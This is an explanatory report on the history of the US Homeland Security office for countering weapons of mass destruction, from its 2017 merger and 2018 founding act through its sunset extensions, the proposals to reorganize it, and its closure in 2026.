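# The instability of the US Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction, 2017–2026

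## What the office was and how it was put together

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, which no longer exists, was the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The Trump administration proposed dismantling it in its fiscal 2026 budget, and Congress agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, a guide to that year's spending law. In spring 2026 the office's programs moved to other parts of DHS, including Customs and Border Protection, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Science and Technology Directorate (S&T). Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reported that a civil service coordinator would replace the Assistant Secretary who had headed the office, and expected the subject to lose considerable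 influence inside the department.

DHS formed the office in December 2017 from two older offices that did rather different work. In 2025 Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* put its staff at just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

### The two predecessors

The larger of the two was the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), which DHS set up in April 2005 to guard against a smuggled nuclear weapon or a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. According to AllGov's profile of the agency, *Domestic Nuclear Detection Office*, the Defense Science Board (a panel that advises the Pentagon) had called for radiation detectors at ports and borders in 1997 and looked at the problem again in 2001, without result. In 2005 President George W. Bush ordered a domestic detection system, and DHS officials decided that it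 needed its own office.

DNDO paid others to develop detectors, tested them, and supplied the ones it approved to customs officials, border guards and the Coast Guard. Much of its early work was on portal monitors, large devices that screen vehicles, people and cargo entering the country. The first models used plastic sensors, which detect radiation but cannot distinguish highly enriched uranium from a load of ceramic tile, so DNDO began developing a successor that could identify the material. Government watchdogs and members of Congress complained that DNDO's tests of the expensive new monitors were not objective.

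AllGov reports that as of 2007, 48 of DNDO's staff (32%) were on loan from other agencies and 70 (47%) were contractors. That implies a total of about 150, of whom only about 30 were DNDO's own employees. Bush requested $227 million for DNDO's first year, but Congress cut $100 million from the request, with some members arguing that DNDO lacked a clear direction. Senator Joseph Lieberman objected to having DNDO as a separate research body because DHS already had S&T and nobody had shown that S&T could not do the job. Congress eventually moved the research programs to S&T when it broke up the office in 2026.

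The Office of Health Affairs (OHA), which DHS set up in 2007, was the smaller predecessor. It housed the department's chief medical officer, looked after the health of the DHS workforce and helped prepare for the medical consequences of a CBRN attack. It also ran the department's biological detection and surveillance. Defense Daily's *New CWMD Office Will Integrate Chem-Bio Needs Into DNDO Business Model* lists two programs that OHA took in at its creation: BioWatch, which samples city air for dangerous microbes, and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC), which combines data on disease outbreaks from many agencies.

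One DHS office handled nuclear detection, but several shared responsibility for biological defense. OHA coordinated only some of the chemical and biological defense work. S&T did the research for it and also assessed the risk of terrorist attacks, and the department's policy and operations staffs each handled part of the work. *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018* (2018), the House Committee on Homeland Security's report on H.R. 6198, gives this division of responsibilities as the reason for a merger. H.R. 6198 was a forerunner of the bill that became the founding law of the countering-WMD office. The Obama administration had already proposed a merger, without success.

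### The merger of December 2017

DHS carried out the merger under section 872 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security reorganize the department after notifying Congress. On 6 October 2017 Elaine Duke, then Acting Secretary, wrote to the leaders of the House committee that she intended to use it. She wrote that DHS believed terrorist groups were actively pursuing CBRN weapons and testing them on battlefields, and that the department was not well organized to meet the threat. The merger took effect on 5 December, sixty days after the letter.

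The new office absorbed all of DNDO and most of OHA, though the OHA staff responsible for DHS employees' health moved to the Management Directorate. It also took over terrorism risk assessments from S&T and chemical and biological functions from the policy and operations staffs. S&T kept its chemical and biological research. Because DNDO had always done its own nuclear research, the new office began with a nuclear research arm but no biological one.

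The office's first head also came from the nuclear side. Crews (2017), in *DHS Forms Office to Coordinate Efforts Against Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reported that Kirstjen Nielsen, the new Secretary, put the office under James McDonnell, the director of DNDO. Nielsen said she made the change because intelligence, operations and work with other agencies and countries needed to be in one place. A DHS official told Defense Daily that the plan was to apply DNDO's way of working to chemical and biological detection.

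The reorganization changed less than the announcement suggested. Section 872 does not let a Secretary abolish a unit that Congress has written into law, and DNDO had its own title in the Homeland Security Act. The House Committee on Homeland Security observed that the reorganization had added one accountable official at the top but left the structure, location and daily functioning of the offices underneath unchanged. DHS knew this, and sent Congress a draft law on 14 December 2017, nine days after the merger.

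### What the 2018 act fixed in law

Congress took a year to establish the office in law. The House passed the *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018* on 10 December 2018, the Senate passed it on 18 December, and President Trump signed it on 21 December. The act abolished the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and the Office of Health Affairs and moved their staff, money and functions into the office. It also put the office under an Assistant Secretary, whom the President appoints without Senate confirmation.

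The Assistant Secretary's duties were to serve as the Secretary's principal adviser on weapons of mass destruction and to coordinate the department's efforts against them. The office had to develop strategy and policy for detecting and protecting against unauthorized CBRN materials, and to coordinate with other federal efforts. The chief medical officer now reported to the Assistant Secretary, who also had authority over NBIC.

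Much of this was DNDO's old statute with the names changed. Congress kept and renumbered DNDO's sections on hiring, testing, contracts and grants, and added a line requiring that they be read as covering chemical and biological work. Trump's signing statement, the White House's *Statement by the President* (2018), described the act as redesignating DNDO and did not mention OHA in that description.

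The limits on the office's authority mattered more to what came later than its duties did. Under section 1922 of the amended law, the Assistant Secretary's authority could not diminish any other officer's command over the functions, personnel, funds or assets of any DHS component or other agency. A separate clause protected FEMA from losing any function or asset to the office. The Assistant Secretary could therefore buy detectors for customs officers but not tell them how to use the equipment, and could write a department-wide strategy but not make the rest of the department follow it. To coordinate their work, the office had to rely on persuasion and on having money to distribute.

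Members of Congress seem to have expected some friction with S&T. The final act kept an amendment by Representative Donald Payne that required DHS to report every year on how the Assistant Secretary was coordinating with S&T on research.

### Its main programs

- Radiation detection purchases: the office bought portal monitors and portable detectors for customs officers, the Coast Guard and other front-line staff.
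- Securing the Cities: it helped state and local governments in high-risk urban areas find nuclear or radiological material that had slipped out of legal control.
- BioWatch: it ran a network of air samplers in large cities, whose filters laboratories tested for dangerous microbes.
- NBIC: it combined data on human, animal, plant, food and environmental health to spot a serious outbreak early.
- Training: it taught state and local responders to recognize and handle CBRN threats.

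Congress wrote detailed rules into the act for only one of these programs, Securing the Cities. It required an implementation plan, performance measures, a review by the Comptroller General (the head of Congress's audit agency) and consultation with its committees before any change to the program's structure. The White House raised constitutional concerns about that part of the act. The act has no comparable section on BioWatch.

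### How such an office gets its powers and its money

An authorization is a law that creates an office or gives it its powers. The 2018 act was the office's authorization and provided no money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an earlier version would not significantly affect DHS spending. Money comes from an appropriation, normally a separate law for each fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Congress ended the office through an appropriation, the spending law for fiscal 2026, which gave the office no money and allowed DHS to dismantle it. Weeks later Coyle was still urging Congress to rewrite the part of the US Code that described the office.

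A spending law usually comes with an explanatory statement that sets out line by line how the department is to use the money. The 2026 statement, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, includes items as small as $750,000 for basic handheld devices that identify radioactive isotopes, which is now part of Customs and Border Protection's budget. Congress put its instructions for distributing the office's programs in the same statement and gave them legal force by referring to them in the law.

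When Congress does not finish an appropriation on time, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends earlier funding for weeks or months, generally on the same terms. The resolution often also extends powers that are about to expire. For fiscal 2025 the stopgap lasted the entire year, which had happened to DHS only once before, in fiscal 2011. A full-year resolution has no accompanying document with new directions, as the same Congressional Research Service guide explains, and most of the old conditions stay in force. The office therefore spent its last full fiscal year largely on terms that Congress had written for the year before.

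DHS funding lapsed on 14 February 2026 because the department had neither an appropriation nor a continuing resolution. In a status report written during the gap, the Congressional Research Service (2026) counted it as the fourth lapse of more than a week in the department's history. According to *Homeland Security Appropriations*, from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy (2026), the lapse ended on 30 April, when the House passed the bill that closed the office.

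The 2018 act also had a termination clause, or sunset, under which the office would end five years after enactment, on 21 December 2023, unless Congress acted. The House Committee on Homeland Security had approved an earlier bill, H.R. 6198, in July 2018 without such a clause, so Congress added it in the last months before passage. Congress later kept the office going past that date with a series of short extensions. An office that reaches its sunset loses its legal basis even if it still has money, whereas one whose funding lapses still exists in law and can resume work when money arrives.

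### AI-bio work

AI-bio work covers the risk that artificial intelligence helps someone cause biological harm, and the use of AI to detect or prevent such harm. The risk side includes questions such as whether a chatbot can coach an amateur through growing a pathogen, or whether protein-design software could help a specialist make a toxin worse. The detection and prevention side includes programs that search health data for the first signs of an outbreak. The term excludes other uses of AI at DHS, such as software that looks for anomalies in scans of vehicles at the border. The office addressed the risk side in a 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats, and S&T is now planning the detection work. According to Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, S&T officials said in September 2026 that emerging technologies were forcing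 them to rethink how they detect biological agents. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, added that S&T wanted more testing sites, partnerships with industry and new internal posts to lead the work.

### Timeline

- April 2005: DHS sets up DNDO.
- 2007: DHS sets up OHA.
- 6 October 2017: Acting Secretary Duke notifies Congress of the planned merger under section 872.
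- 5 December 2017: The merger takes effect.
- 21 December 2018: President Trump signs the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act.
- 21 December 2023: Original expiry date under the termination clause.
- 2024: The office produces its report on AI and CBRN threats.
- 15 March 2025: President Trump signs the full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025.
- May 2025: The administration sends Congress its budget request for fiscal 2026.
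- 14 February 2026: DHS funding lapses.
- 30 April 2026: The House passes the fiscal 2026 DHS spending bill, which becomes Public Law 119-86.

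## The expiry date in the law and its extensions

Congress wrote in section 1901(e) of the Homeland Security Act that the office "shall terminate on the date that is 5 years after" enactment. That made the deadline 21 December 2023, and the clause gave neither the President nor the Secretary any power to extend it.

In December 2023, Representative Ivey of Maryland told the House that Congress had included the sunset so that it could "closely monitor the progress of the office" (Congressional Record, *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Extension Act of 2023*, 2023). He was speaking in favor of renewal, five years after the law passed, so his account is not quite a record of what members thought in 2018.

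The act's other deadlines do fit his explanation, though. DHS had a year to send Congress a strategy for the office, and it had to report annually on how it organized its CBRN work and whether the law needed changing. For Securing the Cities, DHS had one year to write a plan and another year to report on results, after which the Comptroller General had 18 months to review both. On that timetable, the Comptroller General's review would have reached Congress by about June 2022, leaving a year and a half to decide whether to keep the office.

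### What would have ended with the office

The clause ended the office but did not repeal the laws behind its programs. Securing the Cities and NBIC each had a separate section with no expiry date, but both sections required the Secretary to act through the office's Assistant Secretary. That post also held the authority to make grants, which the 2018 act had transferred from the head of DNDO. After the deadline, the programs would have remained in law without the official responsible for running them and signing the grants.

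The chief medical officer's post was more at risk from the termination date because the 2018 act placed it inside the office. A 2023 House bill would have exempted the post and the department's medical countermeasures program from that date, presumably because its drafters feared that both would otherwise end.

Congress did not specify in the clause how to wind the office down. By contrast, the 2018 act abolished DNDO and OHA only once the transfers to their successors were complete. DHS therefore had to make its own arrangements for the new office as the deadline approached.

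In October 2023, Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* described the plan to reassign the office's 230 or so employees. DHS told the heads of its other components to leave open any vacancy that one of these employees could fill. It hoped to offer each person three jobs in the same occupation and at the same pay grade. Mary Ellen Callahan, the Assistant Secretary, said it would be the largest reassignment of its kind in DHS's history.

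DHS intended to move staff before 21 December so that nobody's employment lapsed. If Congress renewed the office late, DHS could have brought them back only by advertising the jobs and making them compete. A renewal in January 2024 might therefore have restored an office with few of its former staff, so the practical deadline for renewal came some weeks before the legal one.

The effect the deadline would have had on contracts and grants is less clear. Agreements the office had already signed were with the US government, so the deadline would probably not have cancelled them outright. But another part of DHS would have needed the authority and money to take them over, and the clause provided neither. DHS officials warned that training, detection equipment and funding for state and local partners would stop. The office bought detectors in bulk to lower the price for local agencies, and it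 had 56,000 personal radiation detectors in the field, 16,000 of them with state and local bodies. Those agencies would have kept their detectors but lost the office that bought them and trained people to use them.

### The attempt to renew it in 2023

Congress began committee work on an extension well before the deadline. The sponsor of the main House bill, H.R. 3224, introduced it on 11 May 2023, and the Homeland Security Committee considered it on 17 May, according to Congress Docket's tracking page, *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Extension Act of 2023*. The Senate's homeland security committee approved its own bill. Government Executive reported that neither bill met much resistance.

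Both bills then waited for a floor vote. By October the House had no speaker and could not pass anything, and the Biden administration began to campaign in public. Callahan, who had taken the job only in August, and her colleagues met members of both homeland security committees and the appropriations committees. Los Angeles and New York City wrote letters in support. In an opinion article for HSToday, a homeland security news site, an employee of the consultancy LMI argued that even a temporary closure might make it impossible to get the office's specialists back in time. DHS's own reassignment plan lent some support to that argument.

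Callahan said that if the office closed, it would be the first of the defensive bodies created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to disappear. She did not expect that to happen, because "the office makes too much sense". Aides to Representative Mark Green and Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the House and Senate homeland security committees, told Government Executive that the two men were looking for any way to pass an extension.

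H.R. 3224 reached the House floor on 11 December, ten days before the original expiry date. Representative D'Esposito, a New York Republican, brought it up under a procedure the House normally uses for bills that few members oppose. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. All three members who spoke supported the bill. D'Esposito and Representative Carter of Louisiana both cited Securing the Cities, which served their constituents.

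Despite their speeches in favor of the office, its supporters proposed only a temporary extension with more oversight. The bill would have moved the termination date to two years after enactment, which in practice meant about the end of 2025. It would have given the Assistant Secretary 180 days to send Congress a plan for improving morale. The Comptroller General would have had a year to review how the office set priorities, how well it coordinated with the rest of DHS and with state and local agencies, and how it managed research alongside S&T. Ivey said Congress would provide a permanent authorization at some later point.

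The House passed the bill, and the Senate received it on 12 December and sent it to committee. LegiScan's tracking page, *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Extension Act of 2023* (2023), lists no later action.

Talking Points Memo blamed Senator Rand Paul, writing in 2025 that the renewal "got held up with some small-bore parliamentary maneuvers" on his part. A single senator can delay a minor bill fairly easily, because the Senate usually passes such bills quickly only when nobody objects. The short article is evidence that Paul delayed the bill, but it doesn't quote him or explain his opposition. He may have objected to the office itself, to its cost or to something else in the legislation, and each objection would have called for a different response from DHS.

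Paul was probably not the only obstacle. The House took almost seven months to bring an uncontroversial bill from committee to the floor, which left the Senate nine days to act before the original deadline. Congress had already passed a short extension in a stopgap spending law in November, which kept the office open but also removed the main reason to hurry.

### Three extensions in stopgap laws

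That first extension was in the *Further Continuing Appropriations and Other Extensions Act, 2024* (2023). The printed law is dated 17 November 2023, but the White House (2023) announced that President Biden had signed it on 16 November. The extension is a single sentence, section 144, between a provision on Secret Service money for the 2024 presidential campaign and another on student loan servicing.

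Congress left the termination clause unchanged but directed DHS to apply it as if the office's end date were "1 day after the date specified in section 106(3)". Section 106(3) set the date when stopgap funding for DHS and many other agencies ran out, then 2 February 2024. The office would therefore last through the final day of funding and end on 3 February.

Because of this link, Congress could extend the office without mentioning it. The second stopgap, the *Further Additional Continuing Appropriations and Other Extensions Act, 2024* (GovInfo, 2024), became law on 19 January 2024 as Public Law 118-35. It changed the funding date to 8 March, and the office's deadline moved with it. The third, the *Extension of Continuing Appropriations and Other Matters Act, 2024* (2024), changed the funding date to 22 March. Its government funding provisions consist of two new dates and do not mention the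 office.

The table lists the 2018 act, the three extensions and the DHS funding laws that followed, up to the end of fiscal 2025.

| Law | Approved | DHS money ran through | Office would end on | Days gained | Gap in authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Law 115-387 (the 2018 act) | 21 December 2018 | Provided none | 21 December 2023 | Original term | None |
| Public Law 118-22 | 17 November 2023 | 2 February 2024 | 3 February 2024 | 44 | None |
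| Public Law 118-35 | 19 January 2024 | 8 March 2024 | 9 March 2024 | 35 | None |
| Public Law 118-40 | 1 March 2024 | 22 March 2024 | 23 March 2024 | 14 | None |
| Public Law 118-47 | 23 March 2024 | 30 September 2024 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possible from 23 March 2024 |
| Public Law 118-83 | 26 September 2024 | December 2024 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possible |
| Public Law 118-158 | 21 December 2024 | 14 March 2025 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possible |
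| Public Law 119-4 | 15 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possible |

The three extensions added 93 days in all, and each was shorter than the one before. Congress passed the first 34 days before the office was due to end, the second 15 days before and the third 8 days before. The full-year spending law followed on 23 March 2024, the day the office would have ended.

### After 23 March 2024

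It is uncertain whether Congress extended the office again in March 2024. The Congressional Research Service records that the stopgaps for DHS ran out on 22 March, and GovInfo's *Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024) gives 23 March as the approval date of the law that replaced them. That law funded DHS for the rest of the fiscal year, but the link to the stopgap date could not extend the office beyond 23 March, so the office needed a separate new provision.

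One obvious place for an extension for the office was Division G of the *Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024), where Congress gathered extensions of various expiring powers. Division G renewed several DHS authorities until 30 September 2024, including E-Verify, the system employers use to check a worker's right to work, and a program that protects federal computer networks. It did not include the office. The omission suggests a lapse but does not prove one, because the same law has a separate division for DHS with its own general provisions, and Congress could have put an extension there instead.

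If the 2024 DHS spending act extended the office, the extension may have lasted a long time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 was based on that act and carried forward its provisions, except for the last four general provisions. Whether an extension of the office continued would have depended on where it appeared in the act and whether its wording tied it to a particular date.

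The US Code, the official compilation of federal law, does not settle the question. In 2025 the U.S. Code's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* still gave the end date as five years after 21 December 2018, a date that had passed about eighteen months earlier. Counsel Stack's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, a legal publisher's copy of the same section, is current through Public Law 119-102, later than the law that closed the office. It lists only the 2018 act as the section's source. This is good evidence that Congress never permanently amended the clause, but it doesn't help much with temporary extensions, because the three that certainly happened do not appear in the section either.

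Talking Points Memo wrote that the office still had its appropriated funds but "didn't have the same congressional authorization", and that this made it legally easier to close. If its authorization had lapsed, the office operated for about two years after its legal end. Congress kept funding it throughout, but this is only weak evidence that few members considered it defunct, because Congress often funds programs whose authorization has expired. Agencies generally treat the new appropriation as permission to continue. That is harder to do when the law says the office itself "shall terminate" than when only the permission to spend has lapsed.

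In 2025, an outside partner would have had trouble finding out whether the office had a secure legal basis. The section of law that created it gave an expiry date that had already passed, and any extension would have been in the general provisions of a spending law hundreds of pages long.

### H.R. 7512

The last attempt to change the expiry date was H.R. 7512, which Representative Andy Ogles introduced on 11 February 2026, three days before DHS funding lapsed and nine months after the administration had asked Congress to dismantle the office. The bill would have replaced the five-year formula with a fixed date, 28 February 2027. It would not have changed the office's mission, funding or operations, according to the summary on congress.wiki, a site that analyzes bills.

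According to the same summary, the bill would have given federal and local agencies a clear date to plan around but delayed debate about reforming the office. Both points are fair, though by then the choice was no longer between a quick extension and a thorough reform. A bill introduced in February 2026 could have given the office little more than a year of further authority, and the 2023 bill, which had far more support, had offered only two years.

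H.R. 7512 went to the House Homeland Security Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee and got no further. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7512* still listed it in committee in June 2026, after the office had closed.

The bill's official title describes it as extending the office's authorization, but this is only weak evidence that the authorization was still in force. The 2023 bill had a nearly identical title, and Congress can use the same wording to revive an authority that has already lapsed.

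### What the deadlines measure

The first extension guaranteed the office's existence for 78 days from the day it passed, the second for 50 days, and the third for 22. An official who signed a one-year agreement in early March 2024 was therefore committing an office that was legally due to end that month.

These figures measure the office's exposure to expiry, not its odds of closing. In the winter of 2023–24, Congress extended the office every time a deadline came near, both homeland security committees had approved longer renewals, and nobody in the House debate argued for letting it end. Read as a forecast, the 22-day figure for March 2024 would have been wrong by about two years.

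Congress closed the office through the 2026 spending law, not through any of the expiry dates, and a later expiry date would probably not have prevented the closure. If H.R. 3224 had become law in December 2023, its two-year extension would have run out a few months before the office closed. H.R. 7512 would have kept the office authorized until February 2027, but the office could not have paid its staff without an appropriation.

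## Proposals to merge, split or abolish it, 2013 to 2025

The idea of a single DHS office for weapons of mass destruction predated the 2017 merger by several years, and within five years after it DHS and Congress were rearranging the office again. Most proposals to merge, split or abolish the office failed. Apart from the 2018 act, the successful ones took effect through the Secretary's reorganization power or a spending law.

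### Plans for a single office, 2013–2016

Committee reports accompanying the fiscal 2013 spending law directed DHS to review its programs on weapons of mass destruction and consider merging them, according to *Homeland Security* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. In August 2013 an internal review recommended a merger to Secretary Janet Napolitano, who was about to leave. The recommendation stalled until her successor, Jeh Johnson, began a department-wide coordination drive in April 2014. Defense Daily reported that Alejandro Mayorkas, then Deputy Secretary, approved a plan on 17 June 2015.

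The plan also covered explosives, so officials called the new body the CBRNE office. DNDO and OHA would have remained intact inside it, both reporting to a new assistant secretary. The new office would also have absorbed the Office for Bombing Prevention from the department's infrastructure protection directorate. Otherwise the plan drew on the same parts of DHS as the 2017 merger and divided research the same way, with only nuclear research inside the new office.

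Officials defended the plan at a House hearing on 14 July 2015. Kathryn Brinsfield, the head of OHA, said a single office would raise the subject's standing and make it easier to coordinate detection and response with states and cities. The Washington Times (2015) described the plan as a "one-stop shop" and reported lawmakers' complaints that the long delay had left the country vulnerable. DHS expected the merger neither to cost nor to save money. Representative Payne pointed out that much would stay outside the new office, including most of S&T's work on these threats and related parts of FEMA and the infrastructure directorate.

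The House Committee on Homeland Security turned the plan into a bill, H.R. 3875, and approved it by voice vote on 4 November 2015. The bill set up chemical, biological, nuclear and explosives divisions under an assistant secretary who would need Senate confirmation and be the department's main representative to other agencies. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security CBRNE Defense Act of 2015* (2015), the committee left the Secretary to decide where the chief medical officer would fit. It also acknowledged that reorganizations "can take a toll on personnel" and suggested retention bonuses for specialists.

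The House passed the *Department of Homeland Security CBRNE Defense Act of 2015*, but LegiScan (2015) still lists it as pending in a Senate committee. In the fiscal 2016 spending law, Congress also barred DHS from funding a CBRNE office until Congress approved one. DHS left bombing prevention out of the 2017 merger, and the 2018 act dropped the requirement for Senate confirmation.

### The Office of Health Security, 2022

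The 2018 act put the department's chief medical officer under an official who dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction. On 18 July 2022, Mayorkas, by then Secretary, reversed this by using section 872 to create a separate Office of Health Security. The chief medical officer, Pritesh Gandhi, led the new office and reported directly to Mayorkas. The office combined Gandhi's staff with the part of the Management Directorate that looked after employees' health.

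Mayorkas needed permission from Congress to do this. A provision in DHS spending laws, now section 513, bars the department from using its funds for a section 872 reorganization unless Congress explicitly authorizes it. The Congressional Research Service traces the provision to fiscal 2007. Congress added an exception in the fiscal 2022 law only for creating the Office of Health Security, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Health Security and Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act* (2022). It isn't clear why the ban didn't stop the 2017 merger, which also relied on section 872. The ban may not have been in force that year.

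DHS justified the change mainly by citing the pandemic. In HSToday's *DHS Establishes New Office of Health Security*, Mayorkas said the department had to adapt to a wider and more complex set of public health threats. Members of Congress had an older complaint, which Representative Underwood described in a statement archived by Vote Smart. She said she had found "a disjointed health system at DHS" that endangered both employees and the migrants in its care. According to Gilmer's *Wide-Ranging Health Threats Prompt Homeland Office Overhaul*, Gandhi's job included keeping the workforce healthy, arranging care for migrants at the border and preparing for the next pandemic. Of these duties, only pandemic preparation overlapped much with the work of an office concerned with weapons of mass destruction.

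The change partly restored what DHS had taken apart in 2017. Federal News Network noted that the new body would partly replace OHA, with a broader mission. The chief medical officer had moved from OHA to the countering-WMD office and out again in less than five years. The staff responsible for employees' health had moved from OHA to the Management Directorate, then back under the chief medical officer.

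### Bills to write the split into law

Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, had introduced a bill to create the two-office structure, S. 4465, on 23 June 2022, almost four weeks before DHS acted. Their committee approved it on 3 August, but LegiList's *Offices of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Act* (2022) shows that it never passed the Senate. A House committee approved a counterpart, H.R. 8610, by voice vote in September but did not file its report until 20 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended. In June 2023, Peters and Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced a very similar bill, S. 1798.

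H.R. 8610 and S. 1798 both assigned medicine, public health and employees' health to the Office of Health Security and left the countering-WMD office with the "non-medical aspects" of CBRN threats. That division is easy to apply to a radiation detector but much harder to apply to a disease. H.R. 8610 would have made the countering-WMD office the department's main operator of a national biosurveillance system, but moved its food, agriculture and veterinary defense programs to the Office of Health Security. Different officials could therefore have been responsible for detecting an outbreak in cattle and for planning the department's defense against one.

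The bills would also have strengthened the office. H.R. 8610 would have removed its expiry date, given it an advisory committee of up to 18 people from outside DHS, and required a department-wide review of biological defense. The Senate committee thought the 2018 act had left the office's chemical and biological duties too vague, and S. 1798 spelled them out. Gary Rasicot, the office's acting head, supported the 2022 Senate bill for the same reason. Gilmer's *DHS Revamps Health Office as Lawmakers Plan Broader Overhaul* reports that Rasicot admitted to senators that the office had struggled after its creation but said it had since improved.

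The Senate committee approved S. 1798 by 12 votes to 2 on 14 June 2023, with Senators Rand Paul and Roger Marshall against. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Offices of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Act* (2023) describes two amendments that Paul offered. The first would have required DHS to assess the risks of gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. The committee rejected it, having already accepted Peters's proposal for a similar assessment. The second would have required DHS to give Congress all its intelligence assessments on the origins of COVID-19. It failed by 8 votes to 7, with every Republican supporting it. Paul may therefore have cared more about using the bill to investigate the pandemic's origins than about ending the office, but he could have offered either amendment without opposing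 the office.

None of the three bills became law. The 2018 act still placed the chief medical officer in the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, even though the officer had left it. The Office of Health Security outlasted the CWMD Office, although only the CWMD Office had its own founding act. Congress funded the Office of Health Security in the fiscal 2026 spending law.

### Reports of a shutdown in 2025

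In 2025 Talking Points Memo reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was about to shut the office. Its unnamed source said a decision could come at any moment. The article called the office a target of opportunity, partly because of the doubts about its authorization. It mentioned no complaint from DOGE about the office's work.

DOGE did not close the office. The report was probably right about the intention, since the administration asked Congress that May to dissolve the office, but wrong about the timing. It may also have made the legal path sound simpler than it was. Section 513 restricted spending on reorganizations whether or not the office was still authorized. The administration asked Congress for an exception that would let it dismantle the office completely, which suggests its budget officials thought they needed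 one.

An opinion article in The Hill argued against closing the office because the United States was about to host the World Cup and the Summer Olympics, and host cities would have less than 18 months to replace the equipment and expertise it supplied. The article also said the office's programs built working relationships among responders as well as stocks of equipment, and cost less than 1 percent of the DHS budget. The office's $409 million in fiscal 2025 was in fact about 0.4 percent of the department's total. In July 2025, Congress gave FEMA about $630 million for World Cup security and other costs. That money could pay for policing and equipment, but it could not quickly replace specialists who already knew the local police and fire departments.

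### The fiscal 2026 budget request

The administration released the details of its request on 30 May 2025. It asked for no money for the office and reduced its funded positions from 286 to zero. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* (2025) lists where the functions and money would have gone:

- Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects computer networks and critical infrastructure: $238 million for BioWatch, Securing the Cities, and training and exercises.
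- Coast Guard: $65 million, of which $61 million was for research and development.
- Office of the Secretary: $61 million for NBIC, CBRN risk assessment and the planning of detection systems.
- Customs and Border Protection: $4 million to support radiation portal monitors.
- Transportation Security Administration and Secret Service: less than $2 million each.

These sums total about $370 million, roughly a tenth less than the office received in fiscal 2025. The House subcommittee responsible for DHS spending took up its bill on 9 June, ten days after the request came out.

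The Congressional Research Service gives the amounts and destinations but no argument from the administration for closing the office. In the budget itself, the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Homeland Security*, the entry for the Secretary's office records only that it is receiving money from the countering-WMD office, including NBIC. The distribution suggests that the rationale was to place each program with an agency that uses it or does similar work. That explains the portal monitors well, since customs officers operate them, but not why the Coast Guard should run nearly all the research when DHS had a research directorate.

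CISA was also an odd choice, because the administration was shrinking it. The request would have cut CISA's funded positions by 29 percent from their fiscal 2024 level and its budget by $495 million from fiscal 2025. The new total included $238 million for the office's former programs, among them BioWatch and Securing the Cities, so CISA's existing work would have lost more than $730 million, about a quarter of its budget.

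The administration soon changed its mind about dispersing the office's work. Its fiscal 2027 request, dated 3 April 2026, proposed a new office inside CISA for strategy, intelligence analysis, NBIC, grants, research and testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), only detector purchases would have gone elsewhere, with Customs and Border Protection buying the large systems and other users buying their own portable ones. Weeks later, Congress chose a third arrangement, sending most of the money to FEMA and the research to S&T.

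The table follows the main functions through the merger and the two requests.

| Function | Before the 2017 merger | After the merger | Proposed for fiscal 2026 | Proposed for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBIC | OHA | The office | Office of the Secretary | CISA |
| BioWatch | OHA | The office | CISA | CISA |
| Securing the Cities | DNDO | The office | CISA | CISA |
| Nuclear detection research | DNDO | The office | Coast Guard | CISA |
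| CBRN risk assessment | S&T | The office | Office of the Secretary | CISA |
| Portal monitors | DNDO | The office | Customs and Border Protection | Customs and Border Protection |

Every function in the table moved in 2017 and again in 2026. In about a year, the administration and Congress between them named three organizations to take over nuclear research.

### One office or several

The simplest argument for a single office is that one official should be responsible for countering weapons of mass destruction. Customs officers, the Coast Guard and FEMA all have more pressing daily work than preparing for a rare biological or nuclear attack, and an assistant secretary with no other job will at least defend the budget for it. The objection is that the office's head was responsible mainly in name, with no power to direct other DHS agencies. But this supports giving the head more authority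 as much as it supports having no such official.

A second argument is about expertise. Huban Gowadia, DNDO's director, told the House in 2015 that nuclear detection needed strong technical knowledge at every stage, from research to purchase, and that DHS could not afford to recreate that knowledge in several places. But she was defending DNDO's control of its own research, so her point does little to support putting nuclear physicists and microbiologists in the same office. At the same hearing, Reginald Brothers, the head of S&T, said the separate research models of DNDO and S&T could both work. Brinsfield was content for OHA to set chemical and biological requirements and leave the research to a body such as S&T.

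Supporters also wanted DHS to speak with one voice to other agencies and the states. It largely did so on nuclear detection, even before the merger, but never quite managed to on biology. After July 2022, a health agency or university might have had to deal with the countering-WMD office about detection, S&T about research and the Office of Health Security about public health.

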